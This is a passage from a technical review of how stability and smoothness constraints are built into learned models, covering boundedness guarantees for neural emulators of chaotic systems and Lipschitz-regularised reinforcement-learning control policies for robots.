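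Stable training needs enough damping to prevent chaos, but not so much that the network loses information about the input. Munigety describes this as a three-way trade-off between memory, stable gradients and expressivity, though the experiments do not measure expressivity separately.

In the main test, the network had to recall a single bit from H steps earlier. Munigety compared the fully trained network with two baselines. In one, the network's physical parameters were frozen at random values and only a linear output layer was trained. The other was a trainable linear model. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs. Guessing gives 50%.

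| Steps to remember | Trained network (%) | Frozen network (%) | Linear model (%) | Damping after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 83.1 | 79.4 | 50.1 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 64.6 | 0.204 |
| 13 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 57.2 | 0.118 |
| 16 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 60.5 | 0.230 |

Training the physical parameters clearly helps for short memories, though the advantage has almost disappeared by 10 steps. Munigety puts the crossover at about 11 steps, but the trained network is slightly ahead again at 16, so the evidence for a reversal is weak. The theory predicted that stable training would become impossible only at about 49 steps. Munigety explains the gap by arguing that learning needs a much stronger gradient than detection does. An optional penalty on the Lyapunov exponent was mostly a safeguard, because ordinary training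 already settled at damping values between 0.07 and 0.23.

The trade-off comes from this kind of network and its training. Contraction does not always force a model to forget gradually. A linear model with 17 state variables could solve the 16-step task perfectly by storing each new bit and shifting the older ones along. This shift register is contracting because it loses all trace of its starting state after 17 steps, and a REN can represent it as a special case. The linear baseline had more than enough state variables for this solution, but training did not find it.

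## Learned chaotic dynamics

A chaotic system drives nearby trajectories apart while keeping all of them in a bounded region. For example, the map x ↦ 1 − 2|x| sends the interval from −1 to 1 onto itself and stretches each half to twice its length, so two states a millionth apart are typically a tenth apart after 17 steps. A contracting model cannot do this, but absorbing-set dissipativity allows it because it restricts only where trajectories end up, not how they move inside the bounded region.

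Errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, so no model can predict its exact state far ahead. The usual goal is to reproduce its long-run statistics, such as how often each velocity occurs in a turbulent flow. Measuring them involves running the model for thousands of steps and averaging over the trajectory, which works only if the trajectory stays bounded. *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity* (Tang, Sapsis and Azizan, 2024) uses dx/dt = x to distinguish chaos from plain instability. Neighbouring trajectories of this system separate exponentially, but the system is not chaotic because they run off to infinity.

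### How a small error leads to blow-up

Suppose a network learns the example map with a slope of 2.002 instead of 2:

f(x) = 1 − 2.002|x|.

Its one-step error on the interval is at most 0.002. But the learned map has an unstable equilibrium at about −0.998, and a state below that point moves away from it, doubling its distance at each step. A trajectory falls below that point two steps after landing within 0.001 of 0, because the next state is above 0.998 and the one after that is below −0.998. The chance of landing that close to 0 is about 1 in 1,000 per step, so a typical trajectory diverges after about 1,000 steps. A chaotic trajectory eventually visits almost every part of its attractor, the set of states to which the system settles, so it will eventually enter even a region this small.

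Trajectories also blow up in larger systems. Tang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on three chaotic systems and ran each network from 25 starting points for 50,000 steps. None of the 25 trajectories blew up for Lorenz 63, a three-variable model of convection, but 24 did for Lorenz 96 with five variables, and 6 did for an eight-variable version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts.

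The true Lorenz 96 system cannot blow up. Its quadratic term does not change the energy, as Li and Sanz-Alonso (2026), in *Continuous Data Assimilation with Learned Surrogate Dynamics*, point out. With d variables and a constant forcing F, this leaves

½ d/dt ‖u‖² = −‖u‖² + F·Σuᵢ ≤ −‖u‖² + F√d·‖u‖.

The length of the state therefore decreases whenever it is above F√d, which is 8√5 ≈ 17.9 in this experiment. The networks fitted the motion on the attractor but did not learn this decrease, which keeps trajectories near the attractor.

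### Training the model to shrink distant states

Training data usually come from trajectories on or near the attractor and contain no information about states farther away. Li and colleagues add artificial data there. Their model Ŝ maps a state u to the state one time step later, and they minimise

one-step prediction error + μ · average of ‖Ŝ(u) − λu‖² over a shell.

The shell contains all states u whose norm lies between two radii, both larger than the attractor's. The model learns to map each of these states to λu at every step, usually with λ = 0.5, which halves the state. Li and colleagues set the inner radius to the largest norm in the training data divided by λ, so that λu is never closer to the origin than the attractor's edge. For Lorenz 63, the shell ran from 90 to 130, which corresponds to an attractor that reaches about 45 from the origin.

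This soft penalty hardly affects accuracy. On Lorenz 63, the one-step error was 0.056% with the penalty and 0.057% without it. Changing λ or the shell's thickness made little difference. Raising the weight μ from 0.1 to 10 increased the one-step error from 0.028% to 0.044% and roughly halved the error on the shell.

The more demanding tests used a two-dimensional fluid driven by a wave-shaped force. Its Reynolds number measures how strongly the flow tends towards turbulence. At a Reynolds number of 500, a model without the penalty blew up when it started slightly off the attractor, even though its one-step error was low. The penalised model returned to the attractor. At 5,000, the penalised model returned to the attractor after a perturbation scaled by about 10,000, while the model without the penalty failed to return after one scaled by about 10. Their one-step test errors were almost identical,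 at 15.43% and 15.45%.

These recoveries show that the model is stable, but they are not physically realistic. The target λu is arbitrary. At a Reynolds number of 5,000, a model that followed it exactly would undo a 10,000-fold enlargement in 14 steps, or 1.4 time units. In the real equations, viscosity takes 5,000 time units to shrink the broadest flow patterns by a factor of e. This mismatch does not matter for statistics on the attractor, but the model cannot predict how a real flow would recover from a large disturbance.

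The penalty also does not guarantee dissipativity. Training applies it only to samples from the shell, not to the gap between the attractor and the shell, which for Lorenz 63 extends from 45 to 90. A single step could also carry a state across the shell without landing in it. Li and colleagues observed that their Lorenz model shrinks states beyond the shell too, but the training does not guarantee this.

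### Switching to a shrinking map

To get a guarantee, Li and colleagues modify the model after training:

Ŝ′(u) = ρ·Ŝ(u) + (1 − ρ)·λu, with ρ = 1/(1 + e^(β(‖u‖ − r))).

The network determines the next state near the attractor, where ρ is close to 1, and the shrinking map determines it far beyond the radius r, where ρ is close to 0. For Lorenz 63, Li and colleagues use r = 100 and β = 0.1, which makes ρ equal to 0.5 for a state of length 100 and 0.0067 for one of length 150. With λ = 0.5, the combined map shrinks a state of length 150 even if the network alone would enlarge it 75-fold.

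The guarantee holds for any weights. The output of an ordinary ReLU network grows at most linearly with its input, while ρ falls exponentially, so the combined map shrinks every state far enough from the origin. States closer to the origin can move only a limited distance in one step. The model therefore has an absorbing set, although its size depends on the network.

The switch has some disadvantages. The designer has to choose r in advance, and the dynamics are less smooth in the transition between the two maps because training doesn't include it. The switch also slightly changes predictions on the attractor. For a state of length 45, it moves the prediction 0.4% of the way towards λu, a shift of roughly 0.2% of the state's length and more than three times the network's average one-step error. A larger β would reduce this shift but make the transition more abrupt.

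Shrinking distant states does not always bring them back to the attractor either. If the learned map with slope 2.002 is modified to halve every state whose size exceeds 2, a trajectory that has escaped to −1.9 continues to −2.80, −1.40, −1.81, −2.62 and −1.31. It stays bounded but never returns to the interval from −1 to 1, because half of any number above 2 is above 1. Li and colleagues recommend using the penalty and the switch together, so that the network learns to return to the attractor and the switch serves as a safeguard. However, the proof covers the switch, which they show only for Lorenz 63, while their strongest experimental evidence, on turbulence, relies on the penalty.

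### Learning the bounded region

Tang and colleagues let the model learn the bounded region instead of specifying it in advance. They work in continuous time and train a quadratic energy

V(x) = (x − x₀)ᵀQ(x − x₀)

together with the dynamics. The states with V ≤ c form an ellipsoid, and the model has to satisfy

dV/dt ≤ c − V.

Outside the ellipsoid, the right-hand side is negative, so the energy must fall. Inside, the energy may rise, but more slowly as it approaches c. Manek and Kolter's projection, with V − c in place of αV, enforces the condition. The zero gradient at the centre of the ellipsoid causes no problem because the condition holds easily there, so the projection makes no correction.

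None of the constrained model's trajectories diverged. On Lorenz 63, the ordinary network was also stable, and its energy spectrum had a slightly smaller error than the constrained model's (0.00064% compared with 0.00074%). Like other continuous-time guarantees, the proof does not strictly apply to the computed trajectories, which advance in steps of 0.01.

Tang and Azizan then worked with Andrea Goertzen on *ECO*, short for Energy-Constrained Operator, which imposes the condition on the discrete steps themselves. It starts from two requirements on the state wₜ:

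- Outside the ellipsoid, the energy must fall by a fixed factor: V(wₜ₊₁) ≤ αV(wₜ), with α between 0 and 1.
- Inside the ellipsoid, the next state must also be inside: V(wₜ₊₁) ≤ c.

A trajectory that starts outside must then enter after finitely many steps. With α = 0.99 and a starting energy of 100c, it takes at most 459 steps, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 1/100. To avoid treating the two cases separately, ECO combines them into a single condition:

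V(wₜ₊₁) ≤ α[V(wₜ) + ReLU(c − V(wₜ))].

The bracket equals the larger of V(wₜ) and c. Outside the ellipsoid, the constraint is therefore the same as the first requirement. Inside, it becomes V(wₜ₊₁) ≤ αc, which is slightly stricter than the second. Neither bound limits how quickly two trajectories separate inside the ellipsoid, so the model can still be chaotic.

An ordinary network proposes the next state ŵ. Let b be the right-hand side of the condition. If V(ŵ) exceeds b, a projection layer moves the proposal to

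w̄ = w_c + √b·(Lᵀ)⁻¹(ŵ − w_c)/‖ŵ − w_c‖,

where w_c is the centre of the ellipsoid and Q = LLᵀ. Substituting this into V gives exactly b. Q is diagonal in the experiments, so the layer needs very little computation. The formula does not generally give the nearest allowed point. With Q = diag(1, 100), b = 1 and the centre at 0, it moves a proposal just outside the ellipsoid at (0.6, 0.08) all the way to (0.99, 0.013). The bound still holds, but a tiny violation can cause a large correction.

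### Why α must be below 0.9913

Switching abruptly between ŵ and w̄ would make it hard for gradient descent to learn a good energy function. ECO therefore blends them:

w* = γŵ + (1 − γ)w̄, with γ = sigmoid(k(b − V(ŵ))).

If ŵ is only slightly outside the limit, γ is not close to 0, and part of the violation remains. If ŵ is far outside, γ is practically 0. The largest remaining violation occurs somewhere in between, and *ECO* proves that

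V(w*) ≤ (1 + δ)²·b, with δ = 1/(2kb + 2√(2kb)).

The energy outside the ellipsoid still falls at every step if α(1 + δ)² is below 1. The theorem also requires c > 1/α, which makes b larger than 1, so δ is always smaller than its value at b = 1. For k = 100, the calculation is

δ < 1/(200 + 2√200) = 1/228.3 = 0.00438,
(1 + δ)² < 1.00878,
α < 1/1.00878 = 0.9913.

The experiments use α = 0.99 and c much larger than 1. The large c makes the blending error far smaller than this worst case. With c = 100, for example, b is at least 99 and δ is at most about 0.00005.

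### How large the bounded region is

The hard constraint keeps trajectories inside an ellipsoid, but the proof works for any ellipsoid, including one much larger than the attractor. To encourage a smaller one, ECO adds a soft penalty to the training loss, λ/√det Q, which is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume when c is fixed.

The learned map with slope 2.002 shows why the region's size matters. Suppose V is proportional to x², α is 0.99, and the region extends from −1.1 to 1.1. A trajectory that falls below the unstable equilibrium at −0.998 moves outwards until the projection layer stops it at −1.094. The map then gives −1.19, the layer moves this back to −1.094, and the model repeats the same state forever. If the region extends only from −1 to 1, the layer stops the trajectory at −0.995, just above the equilibrium, so the trajectory moves back into the interval and the chaotic motion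 resumes. The model is bounded in both cases, but its statistics are roughly right only with the smaller region.

The penalty is hard to tune in high dimensions. With 512 grid points, 1/√det Q is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ if every diagonal entry of Q is 1.1 and about 5 × 10¹¹ if each is 0.9. The published formula therefore acts more like a threshold than a gradual trade-off. Even so, in plots of the first two principal components, the learned ellipsoids fit closely around the attractors. A quadratic energy can only produce ellipsoids, and ECO leaves more flexible shapes to future work.

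### Results on flame fronts and turbulence

*ECO* tests two kinds of network that map one function to another, each with and without the projection layer. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) processes a function as a sum of waves, and DeepONet combines one network for the input function with another for the position. For three measures, the table gives the distance between the model's statistics and the true ones (lower is better), with the unconstrained model first and ECO second.

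| System and network | Grid | Values at single points | First two principal components | Energy spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, FNO | 512 | 5.21 / 0.091 | 14.8 / 1.00 | 29.3 / 0.032 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, DeepONet | 512 | 3.36 / 0.030 | 13.4 / 1.76 | 32.9 / 0.13 |
| Fluid at Reynolds 40, FNO | 64 × 64 | 0.042 / 0.044 | 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
| Fluid at Reynolds 40, FNO | 128 × 128 | 0.36 / 0.046 | 3.89 / 0.69 | 1.08 / 0.53 |
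| Fluid at Reynolds 40, DeepONet | 64 × 64 | 1.07 / 0.003 | 2.32 / 1.06 | 14.9 / 0.81 |
| Fluid at Reynolds 500, FNO | 64 × 64 | 1.53 / 0.004 | 14.3 / 0.33 | 12.8 / 0.50 |

Both unconstrained Kuramoto–Sivashinsky models blew up within 2,000 steps, and the unconstrained FNO at a Reynolds number of 500 blew up during an 8,000-step run. The ECO versions stayed bounded. At Reynolds 500, the ECO trajectory's energy reached its limit several times, so the constraint was active during the run and not only in training.

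At a Reynolds number of 40, the FNO was already stable on its training grid, so the constraint changed little there. ECO was slightly worse on the values at single points and about a quarter better on the other two measures, but the table gives only one result per model, so these differences could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer when the same FNO ran on a finer grid than in training, where the unconstrained model's statistics became much worse and ECO's hardly changed.

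The large improvements elsewhere mostly reflect the failure of the unconstrained models, because a trajectory that has blown up has no meaningful statistics. They do not mean that ECO's own statistics are accurate. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, ECO's distance for the principal components is 1.00 with the FNO and reaches 3.12 with DeepONet on a finer grid. For comparison, two bell curves of equal width have a distance of 1 when their centres are 1.4 standard deviations apart.

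More training data might also have made the unconstrained models more stable. ECO's Kuramoto–Sivashinsky models were trained on 3,000 snapshots, while Li and colleagues used 150,000 for the same equation. Their FNO reproduced most of the statistics in a 1,000-step run.

### Earlier boundedness guarantees

The hard switch by Li and colleagues gave a data-driven model of chaos a formal boundedness guarantee before *ECO*, which describes itself as the first work to establish one. Li and colleagues described their model as provably dissipative, and Tang and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024. Tang and colleagues also credited a 2012 regression method by Majda and Harlim with a guarantee, and objected only that both methods need prior knowledge about the system.

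*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) contains another guarantee, for a recurrent network of the form

zₜ = Azₜ₋₁ + W₁[ReLU(W₂zₜ₋₁ + h₂) − ReLU(W₂zₜ₋₁)] + h₁.

No entry of the bracket can exceed the corresponding entry of h₂ in size, so every term except Azₜ₋₁ is bounded. If A has norm below 1, every trajectory stays bounded, but the network can still be chaotic. For example, with one variable, A = 0, W₁ = (2, 2), W₂ = (1, −1), h₂ = (1, 1) and h₁ = −3, it computes 1 − 2|x| between −1 and 1, and −1 everywhere else. Every starting point therefore enters this interval after one step, without a projection layer or a switch.

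*Data-driven nonlinear aerodynamics models with certifiably optimal boundedness properties* (2025) guarantees boundedness for models of fluid flow by alternating between two convex problems, one that fits the data and one that enforces stability. ECO's advance is narrower than claimed. It learns the bounded region together with a neural operator and proves boundedness for the discrete steps that the program computes.

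### Bounded models with wrong statistics

*Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways that models of three-dimensional turbulence fail: the energy blows up, the flow freezes, or its statistics drift. In one experiment, a model's energy stayed in a realistic range for 674 steps, but the flow had frozen by step 86, much like the example map stuck at −1.094. In another model, the flow kept moving with normal energy, but its enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, rose to twenty times the true value. A bound on the energy would not have prevented either failure.

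The accuracy of the statistics also depends on the training loss. Li and colleagues trained the same FNO with different losses on the flow at a Reynolds number of 40. Adding the error in the first derivatives to the loss reduced the error in the dissipation rate (the rate at which viscosity removes energy) from 3.0% to 0.2%, but raised the error in the turbulent kinetic energy from 1.4% to 2.6%.

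Learned models fail faster than chaos alone would explain. Dai and colleagues found that small differences in the true three-dimensional flow grow by a factor of e in 1.15 turnover times, where a turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to rotate. A 5% error would therefore grow to only about 14% in roughly the time their ordinary network took to blow up. In its most sensitive direction, the network amplified small errors by a factor of 2.86 per step, while the largest factor they found in the true flow was 1.036.

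Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, found similar excess amplification in models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation that predict the next state directly. Models that predict the rate of change and integrate it had Jacobian eigenvalues close to 1. A soft penalty on error amplification improved accuracy and stability. Eigenvalues near 1 do not prove boundedness, and here they arise partly because the learned rates of change are too smooth to reproduce the equation's strong damping of fine ripples.

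### Training on the true future of unusual states

Dai and colleagues also train on states away from the attractor, but use the true next states as targets instead of the arbitrary λu. They collect a few hundred states that the network reaches in its own runs or that expose its weaknesses, and run a conventional fluid solver for four steps from each. The network trains on the results along with the ordinary data.

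This raised the median time to failure, counting both blow-up and freezing, from 21 steps to 721 with only 242 added examples. A similar amount of new data from ordinary trajectories raised it only to 47 steps, and none of the four other stabilising methods tested lasted longer than 89. The amplification in the most sensitive direction fell to 1.01, but the model's enstrophy was still 7.4 times too high. The method also requires a solver for the true equations, while the shell penalty and ECO need only recorded data.

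The comparison includes neither the shell penalty nor a projection layer, and ECO's experiments do not include a penalised model, so a direct comparison of hard constraints and penalties is still missing for chaotic systems too. The methods could also be combined. Dai and colleagues ran every model until it failed, and even their best one eventually left the normal energy range. A projection layer could rule out that kind of failure, and training on the true future of unusual states could reduce how often the layer has to correct the model.

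## Smooth control policies

Here the network is a control policy rather than a model that predicts a system's behavior. It maps observations, such as joint angles and speeds, to actions, such as motor commands. A steep policy turns sensor noise into large changes in action, which wear out motors and waste power.

Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in a simulator and training increases its total reward, called the return. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that simulators often let motors change their torque instantly and without limit, so training does not discourage abrupt commands that real motors cannot follow.

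Learned policies can oscillate even on a trivial task. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained policies that observe the error s between a target and the current position, then move the position by a. The best policy is a = s, but the trained policies came closer to switching between two extreme actions. If the extremes are 1 and −1, an error of 0.1 becomes −0.9, then 0.1 again, and the position never settles.

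### Penalties on differences between actions

Mysore and colleagues' remedy, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), adds two terms to the loss:

λ₁‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ + λ₂‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖.

Here π(s) is the action in state s, s′ is the next state, and s̄ is s plus random noise about as large as the expected measurement noise. The two terms penalise changes in action between consecutive steps and between similar states. Neither term divides by the distance between the states, so they control the policy's slope only indirectly.

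To measure oscillation, Mysore and colleagues split the action signal into frequencies fᵢ with amplitudes Mᵢ and compute

Sm = (2/(n·f_s))·Σ Mᵢfᵢ,

where n is the number of frequencies and f_s the sampling rate. A vibration at 20 Hz counts ten times as much as one of the same amplitude at 2 Hz.

A real quadcopter drew 4.9 amps on average with CAPS policies, compared with 22.9 for the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier system with heavily engineered rewards. But the tracking error was higher, at 9.3 degrees per second compared with 5.2, and a conventional controller had an error of 5.0 while drawing 8.1 amps. Removing the similar-states term from CAPS made Sm seven times as high, and removing the step-to-step term raised the tracking error to 14.9.

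Noise of a fixed size can also smooth the policy where it needs to change sharply. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) therefore sets the size of the neighbourhood by how far the system moves in one step. It picks a random state s̃ in a box with the current state s at its centre and the next state s′ at a corner. It then penalises the difference between the policy's action distributions at s and s̃, divided by the distance between the two states relative to the size of the box. It does the same for the value function, a second network that estimates future reward during training. Kobayashi starts from a hard limit on these ratios but relaxes it to a penalty on their average, because finding their maximum is intractable.

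*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) reports that the original L2C2 penalty hardly smooths the policy. One reason is that the penalty gives less weight to more distant samples and measures distance by the largest displacement in any coordinate. With 50 observed quantities, this distance averages 98% of its maximum, so nearly every sample gets close to the lowest weight, which is a hundredth of the highest. The measure of difference between two distributions also levels off when they are far apart, which removes the gradient where the policy most needs smoothing. Finally, averaging over a batch gives the worst cases too little influence.

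The revised version, L2C2-v2, addresses all three problems. It reduced oscillation in three simulated tasks, each trained with two algorithms, and raised the return in five of the six cases. On a real four-legged robot, the policy trained with L2C2-v2 followed abrupt sideways commands that made the robot fall over under the ordinary policy.

### The gradient penalty for humanoids

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, penalise the slope directly. Despite its name, their method (LCP) is soft. It adds

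λ · average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

to the loss, where π(a|s) is now the probability density of action a in state s, since the policy explores by choosing actions at random. If the actions are normally distributed with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ, the average over actions is ‖J(s)‖²/σ², where J is the Jacobian of μ. This is the Jacobian penalty used for classifiers, divided by the variance of the exploration noise. If σ is trainable, training can also lower the penalty by making the actions more random.

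Chen and colleagues derive the penalty from a limit K on the largest gradient over all states and actions. They replace the maximum with an average over visited states and choose λ by hand. The optimisation then no longer includes K, so the finished policy has no stated bound. The table shows their results for a simulated humanoid, averaged over three training runs. Jitter is the third derivative of the action.

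| Smoothing method | Action jitter | Energy use | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Extra rewards for smoothness | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Low-pass filter on the actions | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| LCP, λ = 0.001 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| LCP, λ = 0.002 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| LCP, λ = 0.005 | 2.1 | 26.2 | 23.9 |
| LCP, λ = 0.01 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 16.1 |

At λ = 0.01 the motion is smooth mainly because the robot hardly moves, with joint speeds about a quarter of those at λ = 0.002. The policy also receives past observations, and leaving them out of the penalty more than doubled the jitter. With λ = 0.002, LCP policies enabled four real humanoids to walk over smooth, soft and rough ground. Chen and colleagues did not run the other smoothing methods on the real robots.

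Kobayashi and Yamanaka found LCP less reliable. In one simulated task, it caused jitter under sensor noise, which they attribute to LCP acting only on an extremely small neighbourhood of each state. But their coefficient was 0.00001, 200 times smaller than Chen and colleagues', and they used different training algorithms, so their comparison doesn't settle whether LCP is reliable.

### Building smoothness into the policy network

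The gradient penalty requires an extra backward pass, which takes up GPU memory. Shin and colleagues replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation on a humanoid, which used less memory, and the humanoid walked about as well. Training failed when they set the Lipschitz bound too low.

Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, let the intended slope vary with the state. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, give the output as

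y = K(x)·f(x)/(‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

where f is an ordinary network and K(x) is the intended slope, which a second network computes and a loss term keeps small. If f is linear and K is constant, the slope is almost exactly K. In general, however, the formula does not bound the slope, because ‖∇f‖ also changes with x. For f(x) = 1 + x², K = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the output is 10,000 at x = 0 and about 1 at x = 1.

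Later designs add noise filters or adapt the idea to particular robots. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues put a Fourier filter in front of a Lipschitz controller layer. *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* builds a low-pass filter with a learnable time constant into each neuron. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* uses gradient normalisation and a second network that adjusts the local Lipschitz constant.

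Kobayashi and Yamanaka prefer penalties because, they argue, architectures that enforce a Lipschitz bound need more computation on the robot. This is true of LipsNet, which calculates a gradient at every control step, but spectral normalisation adds no computation after training.

### A benchmark of penalties, architectures and combinations

Christmann and colleagues compared seven methods with an unregularised policy on eight simulated tasks, training each policy nine times. The methods were CAPS, L2C2, LipsNet, two combinations, and two other architectures, Liu-Lipschitz and Local SN. Liu-Lipschitz gives every layer a trainable norm limit and penalises the product of the limits, which is a computable upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Local SN normalises only the output layer, so it does not bound the network as a whole. None of the seven methods fixes a Lipschitz bound for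 the whole policy in advance.

The table gives the return (higher is better) and then Sm (lower is better) for five tasks: balancing a pendulum, turning a cube with a robot hand, and three tasks for a four-legged robot.

| Method | Pendulum | Robot hand | Imitating a gait | Following a velocity | Handstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | −944 / 0.77 | 5,025 / 1.82 | 697 / 0.68 | 5.98 / 0.40 | 3.37 / 0.64 |
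| CAPS | −940 / 0.73 | 4,421 / 1.63 | 689 / 0.70 | 5.99 / 0.40 | 3.35 / 0.63 |
| L2C2 | −962 / 0.73 | 5,190 / 1.64 | 697 / 0.52 | 5.86 / 0.52 | 3.41 / 0.56 |
| Local SN | −1,099 / 0.40 | 166 / 0.09 | 522 / 0.63 | 5.71 / 0.35 | 3.37 / 0.58 |
| Liu-Lipschitz | −1,056 / 0.49 | 1,213 / 1.28 | 644 / 0.66 | 5.34 / 0.24 | 3.38 / 0.60 |
| LipsNet | −934 / 0.94 | 4,784 / 1.77 | 682 / 0.65 | 5.86 / 0.30 | 3.40 / 0.55 |
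| LipsNet + CAPS | −737 / 0.31 | 3,923 / 1.58 | 673 / 0.60 | 5.91 / 0.28 | 3.40 / 0.56 |
| LipsNet + L2C2 | −870 / 0.64 | 4,913 / 1.57 | 678 / 0.52 | 5.83 / 0.26 | 3.45 / 0.46 |

The penalties reduce return only slightly here, but they smooth the policy less than the combinations do. Local SN has by far the lowest Sm on the robot hand, but its low return shows that it barely performs the task.

Christmann and colleagues recommend LipsNet with L2C2, which reduced Sm by an average of 26.8% and lowered the return by at most 2.8%. These figures exclude two tasks whose results varied widely. The combination doubled the return on Ant, a simulated walker, but lowered it from 170 to −281 on a lunar lander task. Christmann and colleagues suspect that training became stuck on smoothness too early.

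They also ran all the methods on a real four-legged robot, after training with randomised masses, friction and sensor noise. This randomisation alone made the actions much smoother, and several methods then oscillated more than the unregularised policy in two of the three tasks. L2C2, alone or with LipsNet, gave the best results. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that the policy penalty has little effect, and they attribute earlier successes of L2C2 such as this one to its penalty on the value function, which would make the results consistent.

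### Newer penalties

CAPS penalises a steady ramp of actions (0, 1, 2, 3) as much as a zigzag (0, 1, 0, 1), because both change by 1 at every step. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced Grad-CAPS, which instead penalises changes in the rate of change, which are 0 for the ramp and 2 in size for the zigzag. ASAP, the method in *Enhancing control policy smoothness by aligning actions with predictions from preceding states*, combines a penalty of this kind with one that compares actions in states reachable from the same previous state.

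*Athena-WBC* (2026) compares CAPS and Grad-CAPS on 4,319 humanoid motion clips. CAPS produced less high-frequency action energy than a reference controller on only 584 clips. Grad-CAPS produced less on most clips, but CAPS followed the motions more accurately.

*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) smooths the value network that guides training, rather than the policy itself. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) sets Lipschitz limits based on how much the robot should yield in a given task. The paper notes that earlier humanoid work typically applied the same limit in every direction.

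LCP's gradient penalty remains in use, for example in *DAMP* (October 2026), a humanoid walking system. The comparison in *DAMPER* (September 2026) covers five earlier smoothing methods on six tasks, but all five are penalties, so it doesn't show how they compare with a policy that has a hard bound.

### How tight a bound a policy can tolerate

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested hard bounds on the whole network. In the first task, the policy had to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright, for which the best policy switches abruptly between full torque in either direction. A Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157, almost the same as an unconstrained policy's −153. With a delay of 0.1 seconds or a small adversarial disturbance of the measurements, only the bounded policy kept the pendulum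 up. Lowering the bound to 3 worsened performance.

They then compared four kinds of layer on the video game Pong, where the score ranges from −21 to 21. The last two columns give the Euclidean size of the smallest image disturbance that made the policy lose, so higher is better.

| Lipschitz bound | Spectral normalisation, score | AOL, score | Cayley, score | Sandwich, score | Cayley, disturbance | Sandwich, disturbance |
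|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 106 | 183 |
| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 | 154 | over 200 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 129 | 99 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 67 | 58 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 54 | 43 |

An unconstrained network scored 20.1 but lost at a disturbance of 19.5. A Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 scored about half a point lower but withstood disturbances at least ten times as large from the same attack.

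In Barbara and colleagues' Pong experiments, the Sandwich policy with a bound of 5 reached a slope of only 4.2 and won, while the spectrally normalised policy with a bound of 20 reached 6.1 and lost badly. Pong can therefore be played well with gentle slopes, but training with spectral normalisation did not find such a policy. Spectral normalisation and AOL may fail at low bounds partly because they allow only very smooth policies, as Barbara and colleagues suggest, but this cannot be the whole explanation.

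### Stability depends on the controlled system

A Lipschitz bound limits how strongly the policy reacts, but the system's response then changes the next observation. The small-gain condition gives one case in which this loop is certain to be stable. Let y be the system's output, n the measurement noise and u the policy's action, and measure each signal by the square root of its summed squares up to any given time. If the policy has Lipschitz constant γ and outputs 0 for an input of 0, then

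‖u‖ ≤ γ(‖y‖ + ‖n‖).

Suppose the system amplifies its input by at most h, so that ‖y‖ ≤ h‖u‖ + c, where c accounts for the starting state. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

‖y‖ ≤ (hγ‖n‖ + c)/(1 − hγ), provided that hγ < 1.

The small-gain condition guarantees a bounded output if the product of the system's gain and the policy's gain is below 1. For example, the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) has a gain of 10, because a constant input of 1 drives the state to 10. Any policy with a Lipschitz constant below 0.1 therefore keeps the state bounded. A constant of 0.2 does not guarantee this, since the policy u = 0.2x makes the state grow by 10% per step. But the policy u = −0.9x, which has a much larger constant, brings the state to 0 in one step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it depends only on the size of the policy's response and not on its direction.

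The small-gain theorem cannot help with a system that is unstable on its own, such as x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), because such a system has no finite gain. A policy with a Lipschitz constant below 0.1 is too weak to stop the growth. The policy u = −kx stabilizes the system for k between 0.1 and 2.1, but if the measurement arrives one step late, k must be between 0.1 and 1. This matches the pendulum results, where a very low bound hurt performance and steep policies failed under delay. The same problem arises for a humanoid that falls without active control, so the smoothest policy is not necessarily the safest.

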